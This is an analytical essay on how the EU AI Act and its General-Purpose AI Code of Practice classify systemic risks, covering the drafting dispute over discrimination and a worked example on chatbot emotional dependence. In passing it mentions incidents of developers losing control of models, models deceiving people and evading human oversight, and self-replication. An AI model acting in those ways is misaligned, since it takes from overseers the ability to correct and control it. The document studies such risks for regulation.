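Classification by benchmark favours risks that already have tests, at least for models below the frontier, because someone has to suspect a harm, define it and build a test before a score can count. For example, nobody could have written a benchmark for chatbot delusions before hearing of a case.

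However, the existence of a test is not enough. Vanschoren cited a survey of 144 safety datasets that cover, among other things, social bias, toxic content and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Bias already had plenty of tests, but the report noted that the Code puts more weight on security and misuse than on such harms, and it recommended funding new benchmarks mainly for the Code's four risks. If the Commission followed that advice, the Code's list would influence which tests exist and, through them, which models the law covers.

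There is still a fair case for benchmarks. The stricter rules are expensive to follow, and a company can reasonably object if officials impose them because of a vague worry. A benchmark also affects only whether a model enters the class. If a cyber test brings a model under the rules, its developer must consider other systemic risks as well. Vanschoren accepted that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms, and recommended adversarial testing by people and monitoring after release. Monitoring is by far the most likely way to discover a harm like the delusions, although the company holds most of the data.

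### What had happened by December 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's online edition of the Act in late November 2026. The amendments that Parliament and the Council adopted that summer left Articles 51, 52 and 90 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission's pages on these articles and on the panel mention no delegated act, designation or qualified alert. The Commission also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The panel could have issued an alert confidentially, since its rules don't expressly require alerts to be published.

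The lack of designations does not exempt the leading models from the stricter rules, because developers must notify the Commission of any model above the threshold, and the rules then apply without a designation. Designation matters mainly for smaller models and for those that a developer has failed to report, and the Commission has limited capacity to look for them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

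The Scientific Panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before August 2026, when it gained full powers to investigate developers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

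Much of the panel's early agenda came from recent incidents. It held a special meeting on 9 October about cases in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission says members also discussed self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor what models do. The panel then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents.

On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the areas as evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", weapons risks, and loss of control. Evaluations are a method, and the other areas are the Code's four risks plus socio-technical risks. The Commission did not define "socio-technical", but the term usually refers to harms that arise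 from how people and institutions use a technology, so it could cover the delusions in the example. The AI Office also invited members to propose topics for later work.

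## How the drafters of the Code of Practice chose which risks to list

The four risks that Vanschoren's report concentrated on, and that take up most of the Scientific Panel's first agenda, come from the Code of Practice. Its drafters listed six risks in November 2024, five in December and four in March 2025. The final text of July 2025 kept those four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the list in March, which started a public dispute over whether the Code had made fundamental rights optional.

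Independent experts wrote the Code, with legal advice from the AI Office and comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the work on the safety part. The chairs and their deputies published short notes with the second and third drafts on what they had changed and why.

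### Four versions of the list

The table follows the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text, *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The word "optional" for the third draft's second list comes from critics.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
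|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; CBRN weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, with disinformation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
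| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory, if illegal | Optional | Example |
| Major accidents; privacy | Examples | For consideration | Optional | Examples |
| Child sexual abuse material; intimate images without consent | Open question | For consideration | Optional | Examples |
| Public mental health | Not named | Not named | Not named | Example |

Putting a risk on the mandatory list gave developers a lot of extra work. Under the third draft, a developer had to set measurable risk tiers for each of the four listed risks, including a tier at which it would treat the risk as unacceptable. Tiers were optional for any other risk it took up. The second draft had required an unacceptable tier for every risk a developer identified. The chairs relaxed this requirement because stakeholders had told them that tiers might not suit some risks.

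The first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk. The drafters worried that models doing AI research would speed up development and lead to unpredictable new models. The machine-learning company Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that automating research is not in itself a risk and could at most contribute to others. A week later, the second draft moved it under loss of human oversight. The chairs wrote that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", but did not say whose comment had persuaded them. The topic is still on the mandatory list because the final definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models on their own.

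Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition changed. In November 2024 it included large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By March 2025 it meant distorting people's behaviour, especially over several exchanges with a model, so that they make a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made. False content had moved to the optional list. The final version covers beliefs again, but it concerns strategic influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. That wording does not easily cover a chatbot that reinforces one user's delusions without any aim.

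The drafters cut back discrimination more than any other risk. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels arm of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, asked them to drop the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal" from the first draft. It argued that harm to a small minority may never look large-scale and that it is unclear how existing discrimination law applies to AI models. The second draft kept both qualifiers and also excluded deliberate misuse. The third draft moved the whole category to the optional list.

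### The chairs' reasons

According to the second draft, the drafters started from the legal definition of systemic risk. They then asked whether a harm could happen quickly, spread from one system to another, or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could do great damage. As practical tests, they also asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it in a model, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess part of it.

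The practical tests favour risks that companies already study. They can't explain the whole list, though, because it includes manipulation and loss of control, for which Vanschoren found that evaluations were still immature in mid-2025, and leaves out bias, for which evaluations were plentiful. The chairs removed the practical tests from the third draft, arguing that they might change and could depend on the company.

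The drafters gave two reasons for their choice of risks in the third draft. They had "sharpened" the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they had left out some serious risks that they considered "better addressed" by the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms.

The chairs also gave a more practical reason in an explainer published with the draft. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to CDT Europe's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from 16 organisations and individuals. The signers, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited had made a serious attempt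 to cover human rights or child abuse material. Hugging Face had suspected in December that the list followed the big developers' own priorities because those companies would agree to it more readily.

Companies had some leverage because signing the Code is voluntary. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), describes firms, particularly foreign ones, as repeatedly signalling that they would not sign a strict text. The chairs had a legitimate reason to care about this, since a Code that nobody signed would not get any risk assessed. But the need for signatures is not a reason to think that discrimination is unimportant or outside the law.

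### The argument over the legal definition

Most of the dispute was about the requirement in Article 3(65) that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs read this as a condition each risk has to meet. That reading rules out bias, however harmful, because weaker models show it too.

People who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and for the Council's Spanish presidency disagreed, in a letter to Commission vice-president Virkkunen that became public on 25 March 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, the negotiators argued that a systemic risk can also come simply from large numbers of people using a model. Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the drafters of recital 110 took it almost entirely from a code of conduct the G7 countries had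 agreed in Hiroshima, which names bias and privacy among the risks developers should address.

CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes a related objection, that the chairs had in effect added a second threshold for each risk. A model already has to pass one threshold before the stricter rules apply to it, and Parliament and the Council chose that threshold as a sign that a model could have a large impact. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the compute threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it because it had many users. If DeepSeek had then signed the Code as drafted, it could have ignored bias and disinformation, two of the problems that outside testers had found in the model.

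On the wording alone, the chairs' reading seems stronger. Article 3(65) mentions reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. The wording carries more weight than negotiators' accounts of what they meant. However, the critics' reading fits recital 110 and Article 51 better.

But the chairs' own drafts don't fully fit this explanation. The chairs had included "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the considerations behind the second draft's list of risks in December, and that list included discrimination. The legal definition didn't change between then and the third draft in March. The second draft did describe discrimination as a matter of a model's "propensities", or tendencies, and not its capabilities, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the third draft's entry on loss of control also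 covers tendencies, such as deceiving people.

CDT Europe also argued that some rights harms get worse as models get more capable. I find this more persuasive than its argument about reach because it accepts the chairs' test. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Its response to the first draft had pointed to studies showing that models memorise more of their training data, which may include personal data, as their capacity grows. If some rights harms do grow with capability, the chairs were wrong to rule out the whole category. The evidence covers only a few kinds of harm, and a harm that grows with capability isn't necessarily specific to the most capable models, but it would have justified asking developers to check.

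### Whether other laws and other companies can deal with the harm

According to the joint letter, the chairs also argued that risks to fundamental rights and children arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. For example, a company might build recruitment software on someone else's model. Whether the software discriminates depends partly on the job, the applicants and how an employer uses the scores, and the model's developer knows none of this. The AI Act also lists recruitment software as high-risk, so the software's provider must manage risks to fundamental rights anyway.

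CDT Europe went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- The high-risk duties cover only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by giving technical information. If the prejudice is in the underlying model, the recruitment company may be able to do little about it. Many products built on these models are not high-risk at all.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many model developers run neither.
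- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

The draft Code also let developers withhold from their business customers what they had done to detect bias in the training data. The recruitment company would therefore have had to find the problem without knowing much about its source, though it could still have tested the software's output and switched to another model.

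Hugging Face took the chairs' point about context further, arguing that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce them usefully in the model alone. It had similar doubts about cyber offence and discrimination. If that is right, context is a poor reason to drop discrimination while keeping manipulation. The second draft had already accepted that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk in the model without being able to reduce it there.

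Hugging Face worried mainly about careless use on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the one the security firm CrowdStrike set off in 2024. Rather than a longer list of the same kind, it wanted developers to publish more about their models so that outside researchers could study such harms, partly because small companies can't afford elaborate assessments of their own.

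### The evidence for the chosen risks

In late 2024, critics could fairly complain that the drafters had put the least certain risks first. CDT Europe cited reviews that had found little evidence that current models raised the risk of biological or cyber attacks much beyond that from existing technology. It also called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised". Hugging Face likewise called loss of control speculative and CBRN risks remote. By contrast, there was already plenty of research on biased models, and investigators had found child abuse images in training data.

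CDT Europe accepted that the list was not meant to be complete, but expected that developers would work on the named risks first and have less time and money for the rest. It asked the drafters to reorder the list from the least to the most speculative risk, or to state that the order meant nothing.

The drafters answered that risk depends on severity as well as probability, which CDT Europe did not dispute. In their preamble, they also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a possible serious harm. That is a good argument for including biological weapons, but not for taking a well-documented harm off the list.

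The loss-of-control incidents that the Scientific Panel discussed in October 2026 have since strengthened the case for including loss of control, and the Grok scandal has done the same for sexual deepfakes. A list based only on past harm in 2024 would have missed loss of control, and the drafters gave too little weight to sexual deepfakes.

### What the final text gave each side

The duty to consider unlisted risks changed with every version. The first draft allowed but did not require developers to "identify further systemic risks". The second required them to treat the listed risks as systemic and to consider several other broad groups of risks. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* pointed out that the practical difference between "treating" and "considering" was unclear, and that developers had no guidance on how to consider something as broad as public security.

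The third draft was stricter than the word "optional" suggests, because a developer "shall additionally select" for assessment any other systemic risk that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the developer decided which risks met those conditions, and the list of other risks was only for "potential consideration". The chairs described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess". The signers of the joint letter complained that developers would now be selecting risks instead of investigating them. They also noted that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had picked, so an assessor had no duty to report that an important one was missing.

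According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final text requires developers to start by listing possible systemic risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then determine which of the listed risks are systemic. The examples include discrimination, privacy, child abuse material and a new addition, public mental health. Developers can no longer leave fundamental rights off the list just because they see no link to advanced capabilities.

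The final Code kept the short list that some companies wanted. Every signatory must assess the four specified risks but may conclude that any other risk is not systemic, so Torchio and Goodger go too far when they write that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks". Because Article 3(65) still applies, a developer can put discrimination on its initial list, decide that it is not specific to advanced capabilities, and assess it no further. Torchio and Goodger thought that the list might be too narrow and asked the AI Office to add discrimination in a later revision.

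## The Code's duty to look for unlisted risks, and how its own list can change

The final Code makes it hard for a signatory to overlook a broad kind of harm, but the signatory can still reject a particular risk fairly easily after a brief look. A good test case is users' emotional dependence on a chatbot, which falls under the Code's example of public mental health.

Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that a person's health, work or relationships suffer. Suppose a developer is about to release one of the world's most capable models. The model will run the developer's own chatbot, which has 50 million users in the EU, and other companies will build companion apps on it. The model remembers months of conversation and speaks in a natural voice. In a trial, 0.2% of users show signs of dependence. At that rate, 100,000 of the chatbot's EU users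 would show such signs.

### How a developer looks for risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out the procedure in Measure 2.1. The four specified risks always count as systemic, even if the developer thinks its model is harmless in that respect. To find any others, the developer must:

1. compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic;
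2. analyse the nature and sources of each one;
3. decide which of them are systemic risks of this model.

At the first step, a risk only has to be possible. The developer works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which range from risks to public health to risks to society as a whole. It must also draw on about a dozen examples, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, "non-human welfare", economic security, freedom of expression and concentration of power.

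Dependence on the scale of the example clearly belongs on the initial list, but the Code has no rule on how finely a developer must divide that list. A developer could list "public mental health", consider only whether the model gives dangerous answers to suicidal users, and overlook healthy users who slowly withdraw from their friends.

A signatory must take account of general research and data, and of what it knows about its own and similar models from monitoring, incidents and near misses. It must also consider anything relevant that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has sent it or published. Regulators can therefore draw attention to a particular risk, for example by publishing a warning about companion chatbots, and signatories would have to consider it even if they disagreed.

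These instructions are somewhat circular. The Code describes research and monitoring mainly as ways to study a systemic risk the developer has already identified. A developer that has not identified dependence as a risk has less reason to interview lonely users or study very long conversations, so it may never find the evidence that would lead it to identify it.

Incident reports partly make up for this. Signatories must tell the AI Office within 15 days if they learn, or have good reason to suspect, that their model led to serious harm to someone's mental health. The limit is 10 days for a death. This duty applies whether or not the signatory has identified dependence as a systemic risk, and the signatory must take the incidents into account the next time it looks for risks. However, dependence usually builds up over months and rarely has a single cause, so a signatory may not recognise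 a case as an incident.

### Reach and the value chain

Appendix 1.2 of the Code treats all three parts of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as essential. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

Dependence affecting 100,000 people would probably count as a significant impact, because harm to public health is enough to qualify. The developer could fairly ask how many of them are seriously harmed, since a person who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening is not necessarily ill.

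It is harder to tell whether the risk spreads through the value chain. If people become dependent because the developer's app sends them affectionate notifications and rewards daily use, other companies that use the model will not have the same problem. If the cause is the model's warm and agreeable manner, every companion app built on the model may have the same effect. The developer could check by comparing its own users with those of the other apps. It still cannot ignore its own app, because the Code requires it to consider the software around a model where that software affects the risk, and to monitor the model inside its own products.

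Calling dependence a product problem would not move it to a different regulator either, but it would leave the AI Office with much less to enforce. Under the 2026 amendments, the Office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider of a chatbot that is not on the high-risk list mainly has to meet transparency duties, while the provider of a model with systemic risk has to complete the whole risk assessment.

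The appendix lists six other characteristics that strengthen the case for a risk but are not essential. Dependence grows with a model's reach and may grow with its capability. It can be hard to reverse for someone who has lost friends or a job. It might make other risks worse, for instance if dependent users are easier to manipulate. It usually develops slowly, although a developer can change a chatbot's personality for millions of people in one update. The last characteristic, that a few people can cause great damage, does not apply to dependence.

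The developer must also look at where a risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources, and several fit the example: the ability to persuade, the ability to handle speech and images, the number of end users, and the vulnerability of the social environment. The list is open, so the developer could add others, such as sycophancy.

### Whether dependence is specific to advanced capabilities

The developer's best reason to reject dependence as a systemic risk is that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. People became attached to companion chatbots running on much weaker models. A cheap model with a good memory feature and a charming persona might retain users as well as a frontier model does.

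The structure of the appendix supports this reading. Samwald and colleagues list "specific to high-impact capabilities" as essential, but they put a risk that "increases with model capabilities" among the optional characteristics. If growth with capability were enough to make a risk specific, they would not have needed both. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs also favoured a narrow scope, and in July 2025 they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Zacherl (2025), one of the vice-chairs, reproduces their statement in *Code of Practice*, on an unofficial website.

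The Code's own list of specified risks provides a good reply, because it includes cyber offence and manipulation even though weaker models can also write malicious code and propaganda. Its wording focuses on the difference an advanced model makes, with phrases such as "significantly lowering the barriers" and "significantly enhancing capabilities". A developer could likewise ask whether a new model makes dependence much more common or more severe. A model that remembers months of conversation, speaks in a natural voice and reads the user's mood well could plausibly do that.

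The way lawyers interpret EU texts also supports identification. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the wording, context and purpose of the Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect. This principle counts against reading "specific" in Measure 2.1 so strictly that no harm to public mental health could ever qualify, because the example would then be pointless. It does not prove that emotional dependence qualifies, since some other harm to mental health might fit the example better.

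An experiment could settle much of this. The developer could randomly assign 20,000 volunteers to the new model or an older one, keep the persona, voice and memory features the same, and check for dependence after three months.

| Result per 10,000 users | New model | Older model | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 20 dependent | 18 dependent | Advanced capabilities explain little, so rejecting the risk is reasonable |
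| Large difference | 20 dependent | 5 dependent | The new model's capabilities probably explain most cases, so identifying the risk is the better reading |

Few outside researchers could run a trial of that size, but a company with 50 million users could. However, the Code clearly requires rigorous testing only for risks that the developer has already identified. A developer can therefore reject dependence as a risk because there is no evidence of a difference between models, even though few others could collect that evidence.

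On the current wording, a developer that had run no such trial could probably defend a rejection, but it would struggle to do so after a result like the one in the second row. It might have no choice but to assess the risk if it had deliberately trained the model to keep people talking by making them feel needed. The AI Office could argue that this is harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess. The Code's definition covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour in large populations, and using a model to exploit users' loneliness and sell more subscriptions comes close to that.

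### What a developer must do about an identified risk

If the developer identifies dependence, it has much the same duties as for a specified risk. The table compares the duties set out in Samwald and colleagues.

| Duty | Specified risk | Unlisted risk, identified | Unlisted risk, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, model evaluations and risk estimate | Required | Required | Not required |
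| Independent outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Limits on acceptable risk | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | None |
| Model Report | Results of the assessment | Results of the assessment | Description of the search for risks |

The developer would begin with scenarios, such as a lonely teenager who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day and stops going to school, or a companion app that shuts down and leaves thousands of its users distressed. The developer would then gather research, test the model, work out how each scenario could come about, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

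The tests must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code suggests that 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. That may be enough to measure a model's hacking skills, but a trial of emotional dependence needs months. In the meantime, the developer could test the model in long conversations with simulated users, though this would measure the model's behaviour and not its effect on people.

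A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than an older one that counts as safe. Any model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the older one, even if nobody assessed it for dependence, unless there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception could help a developer that makes only minor changes to a popular model, but it probably would not help in the example, because long memory and natural speech are known differences that could increase the risk.

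Measure 4.1 then requires criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and it is more lenient for unlisted risks. For a specified risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit an unlisted risk, the developer can use other "appropriate" criteria, though this is still stricter than the third draft.

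The exception makes sense for dependence, because the harm varies so much with who uses the model and for how long. The developer might set a limit of 0.1% of users being seriously dependent after three months. But the Code does not expressly require the alternative criteria to be measurable, so the developer might also be able to use a criterion as vague as "no credible evidence of widespread serious harm". It would have to justify the choice in its safety framework.

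Whichever criterion it chooses, the developer must add a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose it trains the model to encourage friendships outside the chat, and the measured rate of serious dependence falls to 0.07%, below the limit of 0.1%. If the questionnaire might miss half of all cases, the true rate could be 0.14%, so the developer should not treat the risk as acceptable. It would then have to add safeguards, restrict the release or keep the model off the market, and repeat the assessment.

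### What the AI Office learns about rejected risks

The Code does not expressly require a developer to give the AI Office a list of the risks it considered and rejected. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe the process by which the developer searched for unlisted risks, the results, and "any information relevant to understanding them". A cooperative company would include its initial list and explain each rejection, but a less cooperative one could write that a team of experts had reviewed all five types of risk and found no further systemic risks.

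The wording gives the Office a reasonable basis for asking for more, because the result of a search is hard to understand without knowing what the developer rejected. The Code's glossary also defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a report may need to contain more than the items listed in Measure 7.3. Measure 10.1 is clearer, since it requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give them to the Office on request. Rejecting a risk that 0.2% of users already show signs of would surely be a key decision.

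Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers make many judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but are not required to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated for signatories, because they are subject to Measure 10.1 and their Model Report must explain how they decided to go ahead with a model. The criticism still holds for rejected risks, unless the Office asks about them. Lena proposes a public classification of these judgements, so that outsiders could compare developers without anyone dictating what they choose.

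A developer must provide the Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter report in the meantime and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. The shorter report must explain why the identified risks are acceptable, but does not have to describe how the developer searched for risks. The Office might therefore not learn that the developer had rejected dependence as a systemic risk until three weeks after millions of people started using the model.

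A developer may have to reconsider a risk it has rejected. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months and repeat the whole process, including the search for risks. It must also do this if there are good grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident with a similar model. A suicide linked to a competitor's chatbot could therefore lead the developer to put dependence back on its list.

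The public sees less than the Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summaries must describe the results of the assessment in general terms, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to mention rejected risks. A psychiatrist who specializes in dependence may never find out that the developer rejected it as a systemic risk, or why.

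### How strong the duty is

Developers who sign the Code accept several principles that favour a serious search for unlisted risks. Recital (i) calls for interpreting the Code in light of its purpose and, where there is doubt, reading Appendix 1 in good faith. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle and has developers consider how quickly models are improving and people are adopting them. So in the example, a developer cannot dismiss dependence merely because the science is incomplete. If use of voice companions is doubling every year, the developer should also consider next year's users.

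These principles are in the preamble, so they guide how the commitments are read without adding new ones. Under the good-faith rule, developers should interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm, which favours identifying dependence, but also in light of the legal definition of systemic risk, which reopens the argument over advanced capabilities.

Guidance from the AI Office could do more, because signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with it. For example, the Office could explain that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if an advanced model makes the harm much more common than an older model does. It could also say that developers should compare the two models before they reject a risk. Such guidance could not override the AI Act's definition, and a court might disagree with it, but developers would find it much harder to reject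 dependence as a risk without evidence.

The Office can also disagree with an individual developer. Under the Code's statement of objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that completed every step of Measure 2.1 but missed an obvious systemic risk could still face enforcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office therefore no longer has to rely on what they volunteer.

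Even so, developers keep most of the control. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks, even though these are part of a specified risk with years of research behind it. For emotional dependence, developers also decide whether to assess the risk at all.

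A developer can avoid the procedure by not signing the Code. In September 2026 the list of signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. A company that does not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks if its model falls under the stricter rules, and GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges other ways of complying. But the company has not committed to work through the examples in Appendix 1.1 or to record why it rejected one.

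The clause is therefore fairly strong in requiring signatories to identify risks, but weak in what it requires afterwards. For example, a signatory will find it hard to justify never considering mental health, but much easier to justify considering it only briefly.

### How a fifth risk could join the list

If emotional dependence became a specified risk, developers could no longer reject it, and every signatory would have to assess it and define measurable risk tiers for it. People would still argue over whether it fits the legal definition, but they would do so once and in public instead of separately inside each company.

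The AI Act gives little guidance on how to make such a change. Under Article 56, the AI Office must, "as appropriate", encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly in light of new standards. The article does not set a date for a review or specify who may propose a new risk or whether a revised text binds existing signatories. Since the Code is voluntary, a company that objected to a fifth risk could presumably decline to sign the new version.

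Going by how the first version came about, the steps would probably be these:

1. The AI Office decides to open a review, perhaps after advice from the Scientific Panel.
2. Independent experts draft a change and consult developers, civil society and others.
3. The Commission assesses whether the revised Code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states.
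4. Signatories accept the new version.

Only the third step has a clear basis in the Act, and the 2026 amendments changed it. Under the original Article 56 (as reproduced by Springlex, 2024), the AI Office and the Board made this assessment together. The Commission could then approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The new wording on EUR-Lex gives the assessment to the Commission and omits the power to approve a code, so the Commission has lost one possible way to extend a longer list to companies that have not signed.

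The Commission can still take the more drastic step of replacing a code that proves inadequate with common rules, under another paragraph of Article 56 that the amendments did not change. It would be unlikely to declare the whole Code inadequate just because one risk was missing, especially after endorsing the same text in 2025.

The chairs and vice-chairs wanted a more definite procedure. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on review and adaptation. In their July 2025 statement, which Zacherl reproduced, they asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the final Code. They suggested:

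- regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and others, though less thorough than the original nine months of drafting;
- emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare and exceptional cases;
- continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changes.

They also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments, and recommended a foresight unit to do so. An emergency procedure is of little use for unlisted risks if no one is watching for them.

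A two-year cycle gives companies time to plan, but it is slow for AI. If a new kind of harm appeared a month after a review, the next review might be almost two years away, and drafting would take more time. A sudden wave of deaths linked to one type of chatbot would be a better candidate for an emergency update than emotional dependence, which is a poor one because it spreads gradually and experts disagree about how serious it is. Guidance is likely to be the quickest option for most unlisted risks. The signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which exists to help signatories apply the Code consistently, could also agree on a common approach without changing the text.

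The Commission seems to have accepted at least the regular reviews. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and consider updates as technology develops. On that schedule, the first review is due by about July 2027.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the review had begun. In September the European Commission's page on the Code still offered the July 2025 text, with no mention of a revision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office presented a survey of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders that advises on the AI Act. Such a survey could help to prepare a review, but is not itself a review. At the same meeting the forum elected Laura Lázaro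 Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. She had criticised the removal of discrimination from the Code's main list.

Another code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content, took about ten months. The AI Office invited participants on 4 September 2025, and the final version was ready on 9 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). If a review of the safety chapter opened in July 2027 and took as long, a fifth specified risk would arrive in May 2028, nearly three years after the first four. Adding one risk to an existing text should be quicker than writing a new code, unless the drafters also reopen the dispute over discrimination.

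## Which risks developers have assessed under the Code and their own frameworks

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of how its chatbot responds to users who rely on it emotionally. These tests are part of the company's ordinary safety checks. OpenAI deals with its most severe risks in two other documents, and neither sets a limit on emotional dependence.

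Few unlisted risks have got even that far. By late 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all had public safety frameworks, whose risk categories fall more or less within the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to meet the Code and California's frontier AI law, and its categories also fall more or less within those four.

The Code seems to have had more influence on the four risks it names than on other risks. The best example is manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its own list of risks in April 2025 and brought back a year later in the document it wrote for regulators.

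### What companies already did

Companies were already doing much of what the Code would ask for, so it is easy to credit the Code with practices that predate it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared each measure in the safety section of the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports on individual models. For most of the measures in the draft's 16 safety commitments, it found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

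A matching quote shows only that a company has written about something similar, which is weaker evidence than a test result. Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge compliance. Their method also reveals little about unlisted risks, because a company that promises to watch for "emerging threats" has a relevant quote for a measure on finding new risks, even if it has never found one.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that EU rules treat as sources of systemic risk. More than half concerned hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to loss of control.

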